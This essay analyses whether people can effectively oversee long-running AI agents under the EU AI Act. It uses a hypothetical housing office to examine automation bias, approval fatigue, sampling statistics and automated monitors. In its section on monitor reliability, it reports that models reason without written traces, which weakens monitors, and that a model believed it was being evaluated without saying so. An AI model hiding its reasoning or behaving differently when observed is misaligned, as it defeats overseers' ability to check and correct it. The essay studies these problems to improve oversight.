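Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do this over hours or days of an agent's work. Some think people fail so often that requiring oversight creates a false sense of security, while others think better design can make the job manageable.

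If caseworkers spent five minutes, a third of the time a proper check takes, on each of the 2,000 daily housing decisions, they would need about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. A large city might pay for that many. But each file involves thirty external actions, so five minutes would allow ten seconds for each action and no time for the searches and calculations in between.

### How much there is to follow

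METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by how long their tasks would take a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Agents have since improved, and by the end of 2026 the strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A reviewer may therefore have to understand a full day's worth of human work in one sitting.

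Most agents in use run for only a short time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted around 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68 percent of 86 agent systems in real use ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The evidence on how people supervise agents therefore comes mostly from short tasks, and long tasks are unlikely to be easier to supervise.

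Even when tasks are short, a person running many agents can have too much to follow. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August, agents worked six hours for every hour their people worked, and reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their week. One engineer compared the job to babysitting children who sound equally alarmed about a juice box and a cut finger. A caseworker with forty open requests from the housing agent would have the same difficulty telling which one concerns a family about to lose its home.

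### What an overseer needs

An overseer can have enough time and still be ineffective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A caseworker lacks this if her stop button works only after the letter has gone out.
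- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see that there is a risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which requires that she be alert and free to act.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives suitable weight to other people's interests.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. On this account, the first three also make a person morally responsible for the outcome.

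Most of Article 14(4) fits this scheme. The powers to override and stop a system concern causal power and self-control, and the requirements on understanding it concern epistemic access. The Act contains little that corresponds to fitting intentions, which an office can easily undermine. If the housing office judges caseworkers by how many files they close, the caseworkers have a reason not to question the agent's decisions. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may accept a doubtful output because they are unsure how to justify changing it.

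Long-running agents put the most strain on epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker who opens a file on the fourth day has to reconstruct what the agent did on the first three. If she watches the agent continuously, she will see hours of correct, uneventful work. Sterz and colleagues say that overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

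Automation bias gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. When a system is nearly always right, people have good reason to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Telling caseworkers about the bias, which is roughly what Article 14(4)(b) requires, does not remove the experience of reliability that produces it.

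### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise. An overseer can flag a wrong decision (a hit) or let it pass (a miss), and can flag a sound decision (a false alarm) or let it pass (a correct rejection).

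The theory separates two things that a simple count of caught errors mixes up. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong decisions from sound ones. Response bias is how readily she flags anything at all. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong decisions she flags, F is the share of sound decisions she flags, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that she does no better than chance.

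Suppose 100 of the day's 2,000 housing decisions are wrong. Caseworkers flag 60 of these and also 190 of the 1,900 sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. Their manager then tells them to be more suspicious. If they are no better at telling wrong decisions from sound ones, they might now catch 84 of the errors but also flag 570 sound decisions. To catch more errors without holding up hundreds of sound decisions, they need better information, more time or more skill. Once they catch an error, someone still has to correct it effectively.

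### What people miss in experiments

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people who knew Python supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a set of basic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that passing did not guarantee correct code. They fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of the 71 cases for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

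In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory check, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. A caseworker makes the same kind of mistake if she confirms that a refusal letter matches the income on file when the agent recorded the wrong income. In five cases, people produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

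A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the group with the correct task in between, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The tasks were also short and artificial, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because little was at stake.

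In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found similar lapses with an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each used it to run three errands at once, with a full record of its steps on screen. Excluding technical failures and timeouts, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three new items in the cart when the agent had added two. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

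Deference is harder to see in the many decisions that have no right answer to check against. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts evaluate a policy with a coding agent's help. At four points, the analysts chose between two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, against the 50 percent expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

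None of the analysts made a wrong choice, so the trial does not measure missed errors. It is more relevant to human agency. When the housing office has six flats for forty families, the agent's preference could decide who gets them while the caseworker sincerely records the choice as her own. An auditor who read her explanation would probably find no sign of the agent's influence.

### Approval fatigue

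Developers who use coding agents have more experience than almost anyone in approving an agent's actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. The company therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replace the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

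An automated monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells the product and was explaining why it would let the monitor replace manual approval by default. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how many harmless ones the monitor would have blocked. But the testers' own performance declined regardless of how the monitor did, as would be expected from approval fatigue.

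Users also avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code begin with approvals switched off, and 62 percent of users have bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. So if the housing office required approval for each of 60,000 daily actions, people would probably approve them all with very little oversight.

Anthropic's February figures can be read more favourably. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

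That is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean that someone caught an error. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also leave out errors that did not lead to an interruption. Across the wider range of agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

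### Green's case against relying on overseers

The policy scholar Ben Green reached a harsher conclusion in 2022, before agents were common. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. The policies then also do harm, because a government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who supervises it. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often adopt AI to improve on people's judgement and then rely on the same people to catch its mistakes.

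Green's alternative moves the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision in question and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

The housing office could produce such evidence by planting errors in a few hundred test files and having its caseworkers review them at the planned pace. It would count the errors they caught and their false alarms, then repeat the test several weeks later, when the novelty had worn off. If the caseworkers caught one error in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the city could not honestly present their review as the main safeguard against wrongful refusals. It would have to change the arrangement or not use the agent for refusals.

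Such tests cost money, and the result for one office may not hold in another. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take far more resources. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists and that the overseer has attended a course. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which seems hard to establish without watching them try.

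Sterz and colleagues argue that poor results don't justify giving up on oversight. They cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors, and warn against dismissing a safeguard before defining what would make it effective. This objection doesn't defeat Green's proposal, since an agency whose overseers perform well would pass his test. His argument is weaker where a government would use the system anyway, because a mediocre overseer may still be better than none.

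### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person shields the system and the organisations behind it from blame.

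A caseworker who has ten seconds to review each action is at high risk of being blamed for the agent's errors. If the agent wrongly ends a family's rent support and the log contains her approval, a manager can call it her mistake. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify accountability as one purpose of human oversight, because an AI system cannot be liable and the law needs a person who can be. They also acknowledge that overseers may rely too heavily on the system and lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. Unless an office solves those problems, it can blame the caseworker for errors, but her review won't provide the protection it was meant to.

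On Sterz and colleagues' account, she would not be morally responsible for the loss if she could not have known about the error. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of a simulated drone crash, found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The AI Act does not make her responsible either, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer. Her risk of being blamed comes more from disciplinary procedures, press coverage and people's tendency to attribute a bad outcome to whoever clicked last.

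### Whether better design can rescue oversight

Researchers who defend human oversight reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs. They recommend clearer interfaces, training, and asking people for fewer but better-chosen judgements, though the evidence is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

Interfaces have so far improved speed more than accuracy. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a city that judged a new dashboard by how quickly caseworkers finished, or how sure they felt,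 could wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

The evidence for training is stronger. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent in the second round. Participants checked no more often but recognised more of the defects, though practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain. Knowledge of the work also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the housing office, this favours overseers who know housing law over staff who know only the software, provided the overseers get enough casework to keep their skills.

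It may also help to show a caseworker the file before the agent's answer. Seeing the answer first can anchor her judgement, so that she notices mainly what fits it. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters this, although people like such systems less. The extra thinking also takes time, so it is practical only for a small share of the files.

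Asking for fewer judgements is the most promising of the three, because it deals with fatigue directly. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of requests to approve single actions but 39 percent of its plans. Users see plans less often, and each plan gives them something substantial to judge, which supports the idea of overseeing the mandate. Software can also screen routine actions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated monitor. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

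Another method, conformal prediction, selects cases by how uncertain the system is. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95 percent. The agent can proceed if the set contains only "grant", but a caseworker decides if it also contains "refuse". Sterz and colleagues report that, for certain tasks, people and systems together decided more accurately when the person could choose only from such a set. But that probability holds on average over cases like those used to set up the system, so it can fail to hold for an unusual household.

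How well a system selects cases for human review can matter more than how often it is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the second 29.6 percent. At the housing office's volume, people would review 192 fewer files a day with the second system.

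If good selection cut the caseworkers' share to 200 files a day, the same 21 reviewers could spend 50 minutes on each. That is long enough to read a trajectory, phone the applicant and form an independent view. The other 1,800 decisions would take effect without review, including those the agent got wrong but the selection method did not flag. To find these errors, someone would also have to check unflagged files.

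## Whether checking a sample counts as oversight

In a sampling review, people check only a selected share of an agent's actions or decisions. Random checks of unflagged files are the simplest way to find errors that a selection method missed. Suppose the housing office picks 2 percent of each day's 2,000 decisions at random. At fifteen minutes each, those 40 files would take ten hours in total, which two caseworkers could manage. The other 1,960 decisions take effect unread, so the review's value depends on how much the 40 files can reveal about them.

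### What a clean sample establishes

If a share p of all decisions is wrong and caseworkers check n of them at random, the chance that they come across at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a sound decision, so the chance that all n checks do is (1 − p)^n. This holds if p stays constant, the checks are independent, and a caseworker who opens a wrong decision recognises it.

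It also works in reverse. If caseworkers find nothing wrong in n checks, the office can ask how high the error rate could be before a clean result became implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean checks, the office can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

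If caseworkers find no errors in a day's 40 checks, they can therefore conclude only that the error rate is probably below 7.5 percent, which would allow up to 150 wrong decisions a day. After 20 days without finding an error, the limit falls to about 0.4 percent, or seven or eight wrong decisions a day. To get it down to 0.1 percent, they would need 3,000 error-free checks in a row, which would take 75 days, and no number of error-free checks would bring it to zero.

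### How long an error stays hidden

Suppose the agent gets only one decision in a thousand wrong, which is two a day. The chance that the day's 40 checks include at least one of them is about 4 percent. On average, the office takes 25 days to find its first error, and by then about 50 people have received a wrong decision. About one time in twenty, it takes more than 75 days, long enough for 150 wrong decisions.

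A higher error rate shortens the wait but leaves the number of wrong decisions unchanged.

| Error rate | Wrong decisions a day | Chance of a find each day | Average wait for the first find | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 87% | Half a day | 50 |
| 1% | 20 | 33% | 2.5 days | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4% | 25 days | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.4% | 250 days | 50 |

The last column stays the same because each wrong decision has a one-in-fifty chance of landing in the sample, however many others there are. A 2 percent sample therefore works well for detecting a breakdown. If a faulty update makes one decision in twenty wrong, someone will probably notice the same day. When errors are rare, the office takes months to discover the problem, and by then it has affected just as many people.

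Reviewers also miss errors. If a caseworker recognises 70 percent of the errors in the cases she opens, the average wait at the 0.1 percent rate rises from 25 days to about 36, and the number of wrong decisions by then rises to about 71. Under the rule of three, the office would then need nearly 4,300 clean checks instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

Checking a larger share is the only way to reduce the 50 through sampling alone. A 10 percent sample would bring it down to 10 but take 50 hours of work a day, or more than six caseworkers.

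### Adding an automated monitor

An automated monitor can screen all 2,000 decisions. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and flags 1 percent of the sound ones. With two errors a day, it flags 1.6 of them on average, along with about 20 of the 1,998 sound decisions. Caseworkers receive about 22 flagged files a day, and roughly one in fourteen contains a real error. Most flags are false alarms, even though the monitor flags only a small share of sound decisions, because sound decisions far outnumber wrong ones.

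If the office holds flagged decisions until someone has read them, the monitor can prevent harm that a later sample could only reveal. But 20 applicants a day would wait for decisions that were already correct. Caseworkers who see thirteen false alarms for every real error may also stop looking closely.

The monitor misses 0.4 errors a day, or two every five days. A caseworker who reads only flagged files will never see these errors or know how many there are. Her workload would be the same whether the monitor caught 1.6 errors out of two or 1.6 out of twenty. To tell the difference, she has to check files that the monitor passed.

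If caseworkers also open 40 random unflagged files a day, they find a missed error only about once every 124 days. Over that time the monitor would have correctly flagged about 198 errors. One find in a 2 percent sample suggests about 49 missed errors, and so a catch rate of 198 out of 247, or 80 percent. But a single find is weak evidence, because it is compatible with catch rates from little more than 40 percent to 99 percent.

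The city could get a faster answer by testing the monitor with planted errors, as it could test its caseworkers. This only measures how well the monitor catches the kinds of errors the testers thought of, and the most important errors may be ones nobody expected. Planted errors therefore work best alongside random checks, which show over time whether real errors resemble the planted ones.

### What is known about monitors' reliability

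AI companies face the same problem with the monitors they run on their own systems. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI shows its reviewers only the interactions its monitor flags as problematic. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure what share of real problems the monitor misses in open-ended real-world traffic. To do so, it would need more targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to get bad behaviour past the monitor.

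OpenAI has since described a system with several layers in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before people respond. The company evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. This audit can serve the same purpose as the housing office's random checks if it includes traffic that no layer flagged. Adding layers helps less than it might seem to, because monitors can miss the same errors. Two monitors that each miss 20 percent of errors would together miss only 4 percent if their misses were independent, but 20 percent if they missed the same ones.

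Many monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers at Anthropic increasingly worry about this method because, as models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

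Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs some in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful techniques may degrade as AI develops.

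The housing office therefore can't take the 80 percent in the example from a supplier's brochure and rely on it for years. If the software company replaces the underlying model, the agent's explanations may change and the monitor may catch less. Fewer files would then be flagged, which caseworkers could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

Sampling also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone checks it. This is not certain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

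### Choosing which files to check

A simple random sample gives a mistaken refusal the same chance of being checked as a slightly overpaid supplement. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the decisions into groups, called strata, and checking a different share of each. If 400 of the day's 2,000 decisions refuse, reduce or end assistance, a random sample of 40 will include only about eight of them. The office could instead check 30 of these adverse decisions and 10 of the 1,600 grants.

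If both of the day's errors are among the adverse decisions, the average time to find an error drops from 25 days to about 7, with no extra staff. But if both are among the grants, it rises to 80 days. The office has to decide which errors it is willing to find late. It has good reason to prioritise checking adverse decisions, because a family that loses its rent support usually suffers more than a city that overpays. Some errors in grants also hurt applicants, though, such as a supplement that is too small to cover the rent.

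Stratified results need weighting before anyone quotes an overall error rate. Suppose that in 20 days caseworkers find six errors in 600 adverse decisions and none in 200 grants. Dividing six by 800 gives 0.75 percent, which is misleading because the office deliberately looked where it expected errors. The correct calculation multiplies each group's error rate by its share of all decisions:

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0% = 0.2%

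Flagged files need the same treatment. A manager who reported the error rate among flagged files as the agent's overall error rate would make the agent look far worse than it is, while reporting only the rate among unflagged files would make it look better than it is.

Errors also tend to come in clusters. An agent may be right about wages for months and then misread every pay slip from an employer that has changed its template. The rule of three does not cover this case, because it assumes a constant error rate. Three thousand error-free checks in spring are weak evidence about the agent after an update in June, so the office would have to start counting again.

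Errors can also cluster around a small group of people. If the agent makes ten decisions a month about residents of one block of flats, a 2 percent sample has an 82 percent chance of including none of them. Even if all ten were wrong, the caseworkers would see a normal set of files in most months.

The way caseworkers pick files can make this worse. To save time, a caseworker might choose four landlords and check ten files from each. Files from one landlord share documents and circumstances, so the second file adds less information than the first. Statisticians estimate the effective size of such a sample as

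n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of files in each batch and ρ measures how alike files in a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 40 files in batches of ten and a ρ of 0.5, her sample is worth about seven files picked at random.

Clustering has one advantage, though, because finding one error can expose many others. If a caseworker discovers that the agent misread one pay slip, she can find every other file from the same employer and correct them all. Sampling is most useful for systematic errors like this, provided the office searches for related cases.

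### Harms that a single check cannot show

The office must also decide whether reviewers check single actions or whole files. The agent takes 60,000 external actions a day, and a supplier might offer to show reviewers 2 percent of them. But some violations consist of a sequence of steps, like the data leak that Kaptein and colleagues describe. A random 2 percent sample of actions would include both steps of a two-step violation only one time in 2,500. A 2 percent sample of whole files would include the file containing both steps one time in 50.

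Even a reviewer who checks a whole file must read the agent's trajectory as well as its decision. After the agent disclosed a woman's new address to her violent husband, it may have granted her exactly the rent support she was due. If so, a reviewer who compared only the outcome with the city's rules would have marked the file as correct. Reading trajectories would bring each check to 50 minutes, so the 40 daily checks would take 33 hours instead of ten, a full day's work for just over four caseworkers.

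Reviewers also need a record of the original run. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent may follow different steps each time it runs the same task. A caseworker who reruns a disputed application may see the agent handle it correctly and still not learn what happened the first time.

Other harms do not appear in any single trajectory. Two agents can each stay within their permissions while together breaching a rule. In Kaptein and colleagues' example, a bank keeps its advisory and trading sides apart, but an advisory agent that has read confidential deal data delegates a task to a trading agent. Someone who samples only one agent's files sees half of the breach. Likewise, a rise in refusals in one street is visible only when many files are compared. The office does not need a sample for that, because software can count every refusal by street, household type and week. These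 counts cannot establish that a particular refusal was wrong, but they can direct caseworkers to the files most worth reading.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

The US state of Utah is testing the move from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample. Its pilot with the company Nolla Health lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

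1. For 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its prescriptions daily after the fact.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of the prescriptions once a week.

The pilot runs until 5 October 2027. Only adults can take part, and the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, so it cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. These limits reduce the harm a single mistake can cause, which makes later and less extensive review easier to defend here than for refusals of rent support.

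If each patient receives one prescription, then by the rule of three, a hundred flawless prescriptions in the first stage would show that the error rate is probably below 3 percent. Another 500 flawless ones in the next stage would lower that limit to about 0.5 percent. A side effect or misdiagnosis that affects one patient in a thousand would have about a 39 percent chance of appearing at least once among those 500.

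No stage is likely to be flawless. Nolla Health says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real-world cases. If physicians disagree with close to 4 percent, they would object to about four of the first hundred prescriptions. Not every disagreement is an error, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams. But someone has to decide in advance how many objections, and of what kind, would keep the system at the first stage. Without such a rule, the system moves to lighter review once it has treated enough patients, regardless of how well it treated them.

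Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has a similar plan. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may prescribe alone, and reviewers then sample about 10 percent at random. Counting each class separately stratifies the check, so a long run of routine blood pressure renewals can't be taken as evidence that the system handles antidepressants well. A commentary by the law professor Michelle Mello, summarised in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, describes a middle stage in which physicians review the next 1,000 patients' cases after the fact.

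Doctronic has been slow to reach the stages with lighter review. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported that a practitioner still authorised every request in early November 2026. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the programme pending further discussion, because it believes that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. In results from the first five months, the system generally agreed with physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has begun an independent review. The five-month results come from the stage with full review, so they do not show how well checking a 10 percent sample would protect patients.

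Utah officials have drafted a law that would define when a review counts as meaningful. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the text of 24 November, which the state's AI office describes as "not set in stone". Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges each patient's result individually before the patient receives it, and has the power to alter or refuse it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count. The draft also excludes reviews by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess the case.

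The draft would allow sampling. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate under a temporary agreement with the state that requires regular audits and cannot waive liability for malpractice. An organisation could then use sampling to monitor its system, but it could not tell a patient that a clinician had reviewed her case.

### What the legal texts accept

The European Union's AI Act contains no comparable definition. Article 14(4)(a), reproduced in DATUREX's *Human oversight*, requires that overseers be able to "duly monitor" a high-risk system's operation so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Since this duty concerns the system as a whole, reviewing a sample can be part of fulfilling it.

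The word "duly" presumably excludes a token sample, though the Act sets no minimum. The purpose attached to the word is a better test than any fixed percentage. A city could state which problems its review must detect and how soon, then calculate the sample it needs. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing within a week that 1 percent of adverse decisions are wrong, caseworkers would have to check about 300 adverse decisions that week, or 60 a day over five working days. If they recognise only 70 percent of errors, they need to check about 430. An authority could examine this calculation, but it could not tell from the statement "we check 2 percent" whether the sample was large enough.

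The three things to be detected also require different methods. A sample soon reveals a dysfunction that affects many files. An anomaly may happen only once, so a monitor or a fixed rule that covers every file is more likely to catch it. On this reading, an office that relied only on a small random sample would have trouble showing that it duly monitors the agent.

Sampling fits Article 14(4)(d) less well. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation", and a sample gives them a reason to do so only in the files they open. The provider can still comply by making every decision accessible and reversible. But for most applicants, overseers will not use their ability to change the decision unless something other than the sample draws attention to the file.

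Article 72 is the provision best suited to sampling. It requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. These are questions about rates and trends, which providers can answer with a well-designed sample.

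The software company, however, will rarely have the evidence it needs. Its logs can show that the agent refused an application, but a caseworker who phones the applicant may be the only person to discover that the refusal was wrong. The city's reviewed files are therefore probably the most valuable data for post-market monitoring. If the city passes on only complaints and flagged cases, the company cannot work out an error rate, for the same reason that a caseworker cannot judge the monitor by its flags. The contract should require the city to share the random sample too, including the files where caseworkers found nothing wrong.

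For the gravest decisions, however, a check after the decision has taken effect cannot satisfy UNESCO's rule of final human determination (paragraph 26), whatever share of files it covers, because the agent has already decided. Sampling can still play a supporting role when software separates the files that need a human decision from those that do not. Caseworkers can sample the second group to estimate how many urgent cases it wrongly includes.

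Neither "duly monitor" nor post-market monitoring gives an applicant anything she can use herself. By the time the first wrong decision turns up in the 2 percent sample, about 49 other people have on average received wrong decisions, and the sample does not identify them. The office can search for them if the errors share a cause, such as a misread pay slip, but if the errors are unrelated, those decisions stand. A sampling review can work as intended and still leave a wrongly refused tenant without rent support, so she needs a remedy of her own, starting with the right to contest the decision.

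The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) separates Nolla Health's duty to follow the agreed safety protocol from its liability for harm. The company must follow the protocol, but its terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. People who suffer physical harm also keep their legal remedies under any law the agreement does not waive or modify. These protections apply to patients whose prescriptions no physician sampled.

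Individual remedies would also improve the housing office's monitoring, because a refused applicant knows things about her income and tenancy that a reviewer can't see in the file. If both of the day's errors were refusals and only one in ten of those applicants appealed, the office would learn of an error every five days on average through appeals, compared with every 25 days through its sample. People who wrongly receive money seldom appeal, so the office would still need random checks to find those errors.

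## Who is answerable when agents delegate to other agents

The housing office learns from a successful appeal that a decision was wrong, but not where the error arose. If its agent relied on another company's agent, the city may have no record of the step that failed. A law can always name someone who must answer to the tenant, but this does not by itself let that person see the failed step or prevent the same error in the next case.

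### An income check by an outside agent

Suppose a city gives rent support to households whose regular income is below €2,000 a month, and its housing agent has a mandate to ignore one-off payments. A hospital cleaner who earns €1,700 a month applies just after receiving €1,500 in back pay. The housing agent asks an agent run by a separate company to "verify average monthly income for the last three months". The outside agent fetches her wage records from a payroll data service, adds everything up and divides by three. It reports a verified income of €2,200, and the housing agent refuses her application.

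The outside agent followed the request, but the request was wrong because it omitted the city's rule about one-off payments. A caseworker who opens the file will see a figure marked "verified" and have little reason to doubt it.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | What it can see | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | None | Her wages and the refusal | Nothing directly, but she can contest the refusal |
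| City | Deployer of the housing agent | Its own rule, the reported figure and the decision | The decision and the mandate |
| Software company | Provider of the housing agent | The request its agent sent, if the logs include it and the city shares them | How the agent words its requests |
| Income company | Depends on the purpose for which it sells its agent | The wage records and the calculation | The calculation and what the report contains |
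| Payroll service | None, if it supplies only data | The wage records | Mistakes in the records |
| Maker of the underlying model | Provider of a general-purpose model | How the model behaves in general | Later versions of the model |

The city knows the rule and the income company can see the back pay, but neither has both pieces of information. The applicant might have both if the city has published the rule and the refusal letter states the income figure.

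### How the AI Act divides the duties

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a many-hands problem, in which so many parties shape what an agent does that none has a full view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The AI Act deals with this by assigning the parties roles, each with its own duties. Nannini and colleagues point out that one company may be responsible for the underlying model and another for the agent built on it.

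It is hard to say how the Act classifies the outside agent. If the income company sells it to public authorities for assessing benefit claims, the company is probably the provider of a second high-risk system. The company could claim the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks, but that exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and assessing someone's economic situation may well count as profiling. If the company sells it to landlords as a general income checker, the agent may not be high-risk until somebody uses it for public benefits.

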